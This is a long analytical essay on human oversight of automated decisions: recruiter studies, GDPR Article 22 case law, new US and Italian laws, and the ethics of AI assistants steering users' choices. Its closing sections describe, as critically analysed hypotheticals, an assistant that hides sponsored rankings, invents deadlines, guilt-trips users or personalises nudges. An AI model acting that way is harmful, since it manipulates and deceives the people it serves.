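Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job, and they can use or skip the list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

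The ratio is the selection rate for women in the database divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. At 0.7, a woman was 30 per cent less likely than a man to be selected.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no human check | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
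| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.854 |

Recruiters removed part of the imbalance in the AI list, and those who looked at the list and then ran their own searches came closest to parity. On jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio also rose with the attention they gave candidates, from 0.734 for those whose entries they saw to 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they could hardly have been picking women deliberately.

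Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to how difficult a job seemed, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect different kinds of vacancies. The comparison between the AI list and the recruiters' choices from it is stronger because both cover the same jobs. On the 37,070 jobs where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from it.

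Kaya and Bogers compared women and men across all available CVs, whatever their qualifications, so a month with many vacancies for bricklayers could lower the ratio without any bias. The study shows that the recruiters chose a more balanced group, but not whether they chose better candidates.

The Danish recruiters were better placed to catch errors than the participants in either experiment, because they did this work every day, could search beyond the list and were responsible for the result. The system's weakness may also have helped keep them alert. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. If that is common, *h* falls as the system improves, and a company that buys a better ranking system should expect human checking to be less effective.

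### Oversight as a licence and as a shield

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he wrote, the policies legitimise flawed systems. For example, when critics object to a questionable algorithm, an agency can promise that an official will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm acceptable, although the official will seldom change the result. Without it, the agency might have had to fix or abandon the algorithm.

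In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a British police force, introduced a system that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS, they often followed the system. The EDPS calls it "quasi-automation" when a person formally decides but relies on the system's recommendation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over at short notice. Elish argues that people are bad at such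 sudden handovers.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to ensure that she paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She deserved some blame for neglecting her job, but Uber had given her the notoriously hard task of monitoring an automated system for hours.

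Both arguments apply to the recruiting company. The personnel department may have approved the ranking system because a recruiter would check every rejection. If a rejected applicant sues, the company can produce a log showing that the recruiter clicked "confirm". It is less likely to mention that he had 370 files to review that afternoon, with about forty seconds for each. Courts and regulators have begun to examine how such confirmations were made, but that doesn't help a recruiter whose employer has already blamed him.

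### Three replies to the critics

Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The legal scholar Johann Laux developed a related idea, institutionalised distrust, which the EDPS recommends considering. He would design oversight on the assumption that overseers can be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Auditors would rotate, groups would take important decisions, and people affected could go to court. Organisations would also publish the results of tests of their oversight. After the European experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise called for a shift from individual oversight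 to an integrated system that deals with both human and AI bias.

These proposals put the responsibility on those who choose the system, which largely answers Elish's concern. But an agency that badly wants an algorithm will probably write a flattering justification for it, and few members of the public will read it closely. Democratic approval also suits a police force much better than a company hiring a warehouse supervisor. Even after a system has been approved, someone still has to deal with the applicant whose diploma it misreads.

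Better design can make that person more useful. In the example with an error rate of 2 per cent, checking all 10,000 cases raised the number of errors from 200 to 276. If the system can flag 2,000 doubtful cases that contain 150 of the 200 errors, and the recruiter checks only these, he corrects 90 errors and adds 37, which leaves 147. The checking takes about 67 hours instead of 333. These gains depend on how well the system identifies its doubtful cases, and many systems do that badly.

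A second reviewer can also help, depending on how the company combines their judgements. Suppose two recruiters judge separately, and each is as good as the one in the example. If either can override the system alone, they correct more errors but also add more, and the total number of errors rises from 200 to about 420. If both must agree to override it, the total falls to about 132. Real recruiters are less independent than this, since the same misleading ranking can fool both, and two cost twice as much as one. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches lets either person block a match, which makes sense because acting on a false match is usually worse than losing a true one.

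The last reply is that oversight was never meant to work alone. Article 14(2) directs it particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and risk management. The EDPS also treats oversight as one of several complementary safeguards and warns against using it to justify a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it.

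Reducing the system's error rate from 5 to 3.9 per cent removes as many errors as the recruiter's eight weeks of checking, which supports this reply. Green's argument is therefore strongest when an organisation adopts a bad system on the promise that someone will check it. It is weaker when the system is reasonably good and people can recognise its remaining errors. The Danish figures suggest that checking can work in such cases, and Green wants organisations to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on checking.

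### How to test an overseer

Many organisations look first at how often overseers override the system, because they already have the figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. As with agents, such a figure is hard to interpret on its own, and the formula shows why:

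override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The recruiter in the example works with a system that errs in 5 per cent of cases. He overrides it in 4.9 per cent of cases and reduces the errors from 500 to 390. A colleague who overrides the same share of cases at random increases the errors to about 941. Telling the two recruiters apart requires comparing their decisions with the right answers.

Planting known errors provides some of those answers. The EDPS describes X-ray screening software that inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. This measures *h* and gives screeners a reason to stay alert when real threats are rare.

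The recruiting company would need almost a year to plant fifty rejections at one a week. If the recruiter catches 30 of them, the best estimate of *h* is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 46 and 74 per cent. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A recruiter can easily spot a surgeon rejected for a surgeon's post but may still miss a rejection caused by a misread diploma.

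To measure *f*, the company must find out which overrides were mistakes. Two experienced colleagues could reassess a sample of cases without seeing what the system or the recruiter decided. This takes more time than planting errors, which is presumably why companies seldom do it. But if the company measured only *h*, an overseer who objects to everything would get a perfect score, because he would catch every planted error.

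The company could test whether the manager notices discrimination by giving the system batches of CVs that differ only in a name or a career gap, then checking whether she spots the difference in her monthly figures.

### Checklists, audits and the missing standard

Regulators will have to decide what evidence of effective oversight to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist checks, for example, whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

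A checklist is easy to complete, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers catch no errors. An empirical test measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply elsewhere. For example, a test with hospital doctors reveals little about recruiters. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, since a software update or a new overseer can change the result. When the test is about fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, because the various definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

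Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would miss organisations whose checklist results are clear even though their oversight doesn't work. Testing every organisation's overseers with a few planted errors would probably be a better minimum. It would cost far less than a full study and would at least expose overseers who approve everything.

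The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine the operators as well as the software. Auditors should check how much operators rely on the system, whether they see its output before or after forming their own view, whether they have enough time and information to intervene, and whether the organisation's culture encourages people to challenge the system. These checks cover much of what the four conditions for effective oversight require. If an organisation reviews only a sample of decisions, the EDPS says the sample should represent different groups and be larger when the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

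Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into something that companies can follow and auditors can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft is part of a wider framework on trustworthy AI that Langer and colleagues described as still in development in spring 2025.

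A draft standard has no special legal effect. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers may also prove compliance in other ways. Langer and colleagues warn that until there is a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if a company is allowed to justify it afterwards. Small firms without a compliance department may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires.

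A standard cannot sensibly set one detection rate for every system, because the rate an overseer needs depends on how often the system errs and how often the overseer objects to correct outputs. But it could require providers to measure all three rates with realistic users and give the results to their customers. A company that buys a recruiting system, for example, would still have to test its own recruiters, who may be more tired than the people in the provider's study.

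## Human review of decisions about people

The recruiting company can judge its recruiter by how many errors he catches across all vacancies. The applicant ranked 250th has only one application, and she can't tell from those figures whether he ever opened it. She neither chose the ranking system nor uses it. To challenge the result, she needs a right to have a person consider her own case, and a court or authority that will enforce that right.

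### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online credit applications and electronic recruiting as examples.

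A company may leave the decision to a machine in only three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and demand that a human intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

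Our company would struggle to use these exceptions. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need to sift them automatically, but our company has 400. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who fears she won't get the job if she refuses isn't choosing freely.

The company therefore has a strong incentive to make sure its decisions are not "solely" automated, and the easiest way is to have the recruiter click "confirm" 370 times. If that click counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies. The applicant then loses the right to demand human intervention and to contest the result, which leaves her worse off than if no human had been involved.

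The authorities' guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, warn companies against fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Lawyers now usually call this meaningful human involvement. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and only litigation established how seriously companies had to take them.

### When a score is already the decision

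SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted. The credit agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one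 because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling matters to our applicant if an outside supplier scores the applications. If the employer invites the people with the highest scores and hardly anyone else, the supplier may itself be making automated decisions, regardless of what the recruiter does afterwards. The ruling doesn't directly cover an employer that runs the software itself, but the same reasoning probably applies, because a score produced in-house is just as decisive.

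The court gave no figure for "strongly". A recruiter who confirms 369 of 370 rejections in an afternoon surely draws strongly on the ranking, but a recruiter who changes forty of them is a harder case. The court's test also differs from the authorities' guidelines, because it is based on how much weight the score carries, while the guidelines are based on what the reviewer does. A recruiter who reads every file carefully and agrees with a very good ranking could pass under the guidelines and still look suspicious under the ruling.

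A review is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

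### Uber's drivers

Uber drivers have invoked Article 22 in the Dutch courts and before the Dutch regulator. In the court case, drivers sued over accounts that Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber replied that employees had reviewed the cases, and an Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewing employees knew or were qualified to judge. A company that relies on human review must therefore be able to prove what the reviewers did.

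In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had blocked some drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint from a human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European base in Amsterdam.

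Uber is appealing the decision and calls the fine disproportionate, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). Uber also says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The size of the fine will get the attention of other companies, but it doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found that there had been none. The 2023 judgment is the better guide on the harder question of the token reviewer. The complaint dates from 2020, and the fine came only in August 2026. The money goes to the state, so a driver who lost income has to claim compensation separately.

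Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, concludes that when an organisation uses an outside supplier's software to decide about a person, the organisation bears the duty under Article 22 and can't transfer it by contract. The supplier's compliance file shows how the tool was tested, but not whether anyone at the employer looked at a case. After SCHUFA, the supplier may share the duty, but the employer can't rely on that to remove its own.

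He also proposes three sensible tests for a reviewer, who must be able to reach a different result, must be able to see why the system flagged this particular person, and must have the time and standing to disagree. He is less convincing when he suggests that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove the review is real, because override rates alone don't show whether anyone examined the cases.

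### Two attempts to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Our company could argue that automatic sifting is necessary to fill the post, although its recruiter is able to read 400 applications. The applicant would keep her right to demand human intervention afterwards. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which didn't change Article 22. The original wording stands unless the Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

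The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition on significant automated decisions with a general permission. Companies may make such decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

The British Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a person's click of approval isn't necessarily enough. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. But the Act doesn't state what the reviewer must read or know. It allows ministers to specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful, so a minister who wanted to help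 employers could set a low standard without a new Act of Parliament.

### What four recent laws ask of the reviewer

Lawmakers in the United States and Italy have been more specific. California's SB 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

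The Act requires employers to give notice only if they primarily relied on an automated system for such a decision. A law-firm commentary in the National Law Review describes the duty more broadly, as applying whenever a system played a role. The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer will be tempted to describe the score as one factor among several. To counter this, the Act makes the employer prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause shifts this burden once someone has shown that a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, wording left over from earlier drafts. The rest of the Act refers to termination, so an employer's lawyer could argue that the burden doesn't shift for dismissals.

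Lawmakers removed several protections from the bill as they amended it. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, they cut the provisions for gig workers, so the bill may not protect drivers like those in the Uber cases if the law doesn't treat them as employees. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves, while the final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Unions can also waive the Act in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

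California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules, summarised in Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), cover significant decisions in fields such as employment, housing and health care, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This gives companies a reason to appoint a competent reviewer or to exaggerate what an existing one does.

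The Colorado law summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers more systems, because it applies when a system materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the final one. People who get an adverse result can request meaningful human review. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that this requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, understands the output's limits and "does not default to system output". The last condition is the clearest rule against token review in any of these laws. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

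Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 is the strictest for people who already have a job. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) reports that Article 41 requires an effective and independent human decision on hiring, changing or ending employment, discipline and performance assessments. Employees can't waive this requirement, even by consenting. But the article excludes recruitment and candidate selection, including early-stage rejections. The decree therefore allows software to reject applicants, although a person must make the decision to hire. The GDPR still protects rejected applicants, since an Italian decree can't override an EU regulation.

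| Law and start date | Decisions covered | What the human must do | What the person can obtain | If the employer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947, 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer primarily relied on it | Notice, a human contact, a description of her own data | $500 per violation, and a court may add more |
| California privacy rules, 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Significant decisions on work, housing, education, finance and health | Understand the output, weigh other information, be able to change the decision | An opt-out, with exceptions such as a human appeal | Fines under state privacy law |
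| Colorado SB 26-189, 1 January 2027 | Decisions on work, housing, education, credit, insurance, health and public services | On request, examine primary evidence and not default to the output | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, review where commercially reasonable | Up to $20,000 per violation, but see below |
| Italy, Decree 179, 23 October 2026 | Hiring, changes to employment, discipline, dismissal and assessments, but not candidate selection | Decide effectively and independently | Explanation of the reasons and of the system's part in them | The decision is void |

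The sanctions differ even more than the duties. If a dismissal is void under Italian law, the employee can generally return to her job with back pay, which is worth far more to her than a penalty her employer pays to the state.

Applicants in Colorado may for a while have a right that nobody can enforce. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the state's new AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the earlier law in federal court, where the US Department of Justice joined the case. In April 2026 the court issued an order, agreed between the parties, that also covers the new law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the $20,000 figure and adds that, until 2030, companies get sixty days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

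According to Legal 500, the order requires xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that happens before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. If Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and if the court ruled in March, the attorney general could not pursue any refusal of review in January or February. The order leaves the law valid, and people can still sue for discrimination under older statutes.

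### Adding a human does not change the risk class

In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission says that a ranking system classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act stays in that class even if a company has a person make the final decision.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to be used for, and filtering job applications is one of the listed high-risk uses. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes ranking applicants by predicted suitability.

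One exemption does mention human review, but it covers only software that checks decisions people have already made. The software may compare those decisions with earlier ones and point out deviations, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. A program that tells a teacher she graded this year's essays more harshly than last year's could qualify. A program that proposes the grades could not, even if the teacher signs each one, because its proposal comes before her decision.

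The opposite reading, that the human oversight required by Article 14 makes a system low-risk, would also be self-defeating, because a provider that complied with the article would immediately stop being subject to it and to the duties on data quality and accuracy. Guidelines can't bind the Court of Justice, and a draft carries even less weight, but a court would need a good reason to adopt that reading.

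### One dismissal, from score to appeal

Suppose a warehouse in California scores its workers by how many items they scan per hour. The target is 100, and the software recommends dismissal for anyone who averages less than 85 over fifteen shifts. One worker averages 78. She scanned 98 items an hour on ten shifts, but on the other five her scanner had a failing battery and recorded only 38.

On a Monday in November 2027, when SB 947 applies, the software sends the site manager twelve names, each with a score and a recommendation to dismiss. He can see that 78 is below 85, and he confirms all twelve in six minutes. He has only signed off on the recommendations, but he could argue that this satisfies the Act, which lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. The average is 78, as the software reported, but a result will usually match the data it came from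 even when that data is faulty.

A real review starts when the reviewer opens the figures for each shift. Five bad shifts in a row look odd for a worker who otherwise nearly meets the target, so he asks the shift leader, finds the repair request for the scanner and talks to the worker. The Act mentions such evidence, including managers' evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews, but doesn't oblige him to use any of it. Once he concludes that the score is misleading, however, the company may no longer use it to dismiss her.

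If the reviewer only signed, the worker receives notice with her dismissal that the company relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice doesn't have to name the reviewer or list what he looked at. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data, and the company may send her a paragraph giving her average, the target and the period. An earlier draft would have entitled her to a copy of the last twelve months of data, and she could have found the five shifts in it herself.

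SB 947 gives her no right of appeal, but she can call the contact person named in the notice or complain to the Labor Commissioner. If the company has its own appeals procedure and sends her case to the manager's colleague, giving him the same sheet with the same average isn't enough for a real review. He also needs to hear her account, be able to obtain the repair request, and have the authority to give her the job back. He should see the case before the company hires a replacement, because reinstating her gets harder after that.

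In Italy, the six-minute confirmation would put the dismissal itself at risk. The worker could argue that nobody made an effective and independent decision, citing the software's log, which shows twelve confirmations at thirty seconds each. Under the GDPR, she could use the same log to argue that the decision was solely automated, and then demand human intervention.

### Cost and delay

Employers object that these rules pile up. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from a firm that advises employers, describes SB 947 as a significant set of obligations on top of existing regulations. The steps recommended in the National Law Review include listing every tool that scores or flags employees, training reviewers, drafting the notices and setting up a process for data requests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version that would have required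 notice before companies used such tools, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements" even for innocuous tools. The final Act reduces some of the overlap by letting employers that comply with its notice rules skip substantially similar ones in other state laws, apart from the privacy rules.

Reviewing a dismissal costs little. If a proper review in the warehouse takes ninety minutes and the manager's time costs $60 an hour, each case costs $90 and all twelve take 18 hours. The company would spend much more on recruiting and training a replacement for someone who meets 98 per cent of her target. But the penalty adds little incentive to carry out the review. At $500 per violation, an employer that considers only the penalty expects to save money by skipping the review if it thinks its chance of being caught is below 18 per cent.

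Recruitment is different because of the number of applicants. Spending ninety minutes on each of 370 rejected applicants would take 555 hours for a single vacancy. This probably explains why Italy left candidate selection out and why Colorado added "commercially reasonable", though an employer doesn't need ninety minutes to reread a CV. Reviewing decisions only on request takes even less time. If one in twenty rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes twenty minutes, the recruiter needs about six hours, and a Colorado employer would have a weak case for calling that commercially unreasonable.

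Delay is a stronger objection to human review when waiting does harm. If a thief appears to have taken over a driver's account, a platform can block it at once and have a person review the case within a day. An employer can similarly suspend a worker on full pay until a person has reviewed the case. But drivers earn nothing while they are blocked, and the Dutch authority counted temporary blocks among Uber's significant decisions. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the platform could pay the driver's average earnings for the time the review took, which would give it a reason to review quickly.

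Review on request only reaches people who ask for it, and hiring more reviewers does not change that. Someone who has just lost her job has a strong reason to ask, but a rejected applicant may assume that other candidates were better and apply elsewhere. The employer therefore has to tell applicants, in the rejection itself, that software ranked them and how to get a person to look again.

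## The limits on steering a user's choices

A rejected applicant can ask for a person to review her case because someone else decided it, but a user who makes her own decision has no such remedy, even if the system she used did a lot to shape that decision. Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for the cheapest phone plan with at least 10 GB of data a month. Three plans qualify, at 9, 12 and 15 euros a month, all with two-year contracts. The assistant can explain all three, preselect one, list one first because its seller pays for the position, or falsely tell her that a price ends at midnight. In each case she selects the plan herself, so the choice is formally hers.

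### Two readings of the demand

The requirement that AI systems respect human agency can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, a system may influence a user only in ways that help her reach her own goals. The weak reading also allows other influence, such as advertising, as long as the system doesn't manipulate or deceive her.

The draft guidelines of December 2018 provide the best support for the strong reading. In them, the High-Level Expert Group on AI said that systems should support the user's own preferences and limit how far they intervene. The group also called for "business model transparency", meaning that people should know what a system's developers and operators intend. An assistant that earns a commission on one of the three plans would have to disclose the commission.

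Other words in the draft fit the weaker reading. The group described nudging as only "potentially" manipulative, and it interpreted individual freedom as protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation. A system can respect all these limits without advancing the user's goals.

The final guidelines of April 2019 moved further in this direction, warning against "unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning". Herding moves people as a group, for example by telling each customer what everyone else is supposedly buying, and conditioning trains a habit through repeated rewards. The word "unfair" could permit some influence that a strict reader would reject. But the guidelines also say systems should help people make better-informed choices in line with their goals. They seem to set the strong reading as an aim and the weaker one as a minimum.

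If the assistant puts the 15-euro plan first and labels it "sponsored", this passes on the weaker reading because nobody has deceived the customer, but it fails on the stronger one because she asked for the cheapest plan.

If the assistant uses a false deadline to hurry her into the 9-euro plan, she gets what she wanted, but through a lie. Defenders of the strong reading should therefore treat it as an addition to the ban on deception, because a good outcome for the user doesn't make every method acceptable.

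### Every ranking steers

The strong reading, taken literally, seems impossible to follow. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that whenever people choose, someone has to arrange the options. A cafeteria must put some dish at the front of the counter, and customers will take more of whatever is there. Thaler and Sunstein call whoever arranges the options a choice architect and argue that no arrangement is neutral. The assistant has the same problem because one of the three plans has to come first. Alphabetical order favours companies whose names begin with A. Random order treats the sellers equally over many customers but still pushes each customer towards an arbitrary plan.

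A defender of the strong reading can reply that some steering serves the user's goal. If a customer asks for the cheapest plan, sorting by price steers her toward it. This reply works well when the user has stated a goal.

But even a simple goal can be ambiguous. If the 9-euro plan had a connection fee of 80 euros, it would cost 296 euros over two years, while the 12-euro plan would cost 288. "Cheapest" could then mean either plan. The assistant can ask her which she means or show both totals, but it can't sort the list without adopting one interpretation.

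Some users have no settled goal. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off as judged by themselves. The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no fixed preferences underneath the ones they show, so a choice architect who claims to serve their "true" preferences is partly inventing them. This is a serious problem for an assistant that recommends a career or a political article, but it matters much less for one that recommends a phone plan.

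Another possible reply is for the assistant to disclose how it sorted the list, so the customer can correct for the order or ignore it. But disclosure works poorly when users don't read it or can't tell what it means for them. A customer could read "We may receive compensation from partners" and still not know that the top plan costs 6 euros a month more than the bottom one.

The third reply depends on the user being able to refuse easily. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge doesn't forbid any option or change the economic incentives much, and people can avoid it with little effort or expense. If the assistant preselects a plan and she can change it with one tap, the default barely limits her choice. But if the assistant leaves the 9-euro plan off the list, she can't refuse an omission she doesn't see, and being able to reject the other two plans easily doesn't help her.

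Together these replies defend a moderate version of the strong reading. Steering is acceptable if it follows the goal the user has set, and a designer who departs from that goal has to disclose this and make it easy to reverse. This version no longer requires a system to have no influence, which was never achievable, but it still rules out a secretly sponsored ranking.

### What makes steering manipulative

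The weaker reading needs a test for manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, offers the most influential one for digital technology. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Persuasion gives her reasons or incentives that she can consider openly. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, but she knows that someone is forcing her, whereas a manipulated person believes she is deciding for herself.

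On this account, the secretly sponsored ranking is manipulation. The customer tends to pick the first result and assumes that it is the cheapest, and the seller's payment influences her choice through that assumption without her noticing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that digital tools are well suited to manipulation because people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it. They also argue that manipulation is wrong primarily because the person loses autonomy, so it can be wrong even when she loses no money.

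In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung described how data make such influence more powerful. What she calls a "hypernudge" adjusts the options to each person and keeps adjusting them as that person responds, whereas a cafeteria counter is the same for everyone all day. An assistant could record that the customer ignores offers in the morning, buys late in the evening and reacts to the word "last". It could then change the timing and wording of the next offer, and use her response to adjust the one after that. The company could also pool the responses of all its customers to predict how a new customer will react.

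Easy refusal protects people less against a hypernudge, because when a customer declines one offer, the refusal helps the system choose a better one. Yeung doubts that notice and consent solve the problem, because nobody can meaningfully agree in advance to thousands of small adjustments. Her argument applies best to systems that learn from each user. A comparison site that sorts by price for everyone is an ordinary nudge, whatever technology it runs on.

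The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. Suppose a customer is about to close an AI assistant and it displays, "After all the time I spent on this, you're just leaving?" She sees that the message is meant to guilt her into staying, and it may still work. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about reasons. They choose a method because it is effective, not to show the other person the reasons for or against a decision.

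Klenk's account fits AI systems well because it doesn't require an attempt to hide anything. If a company trains its assistant only to increase sales, the training rewards whatever sells, whether that is a good argument or a guilt trip. But the account is very broad. Much ordinary advertising is indifferent to reasons, and few people would seriously call a cheerful jingle manipulative. The hidden-influence account is narrower and easier for regulators to apply, for instance by checking whether a payment was disclosed, but it doesn't cover the guilt trip. A sensible rule would cover both evading a person's judgement and exploiting it, and EU lawmakers tried to write one.

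### The ban on manipulation, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to every AI system in the EU market, including those that are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it down into four conditions, all of which must be met. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must employ one of three kinds of technique. The technique must materially distort behaviour, and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

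Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too briefly for the viewer to notice, work outside a person's awareness. The Commission also counts "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. That stretches the word "subliminal", since a customer who misses the cheapest plan at the bottom of a page was able to see it.

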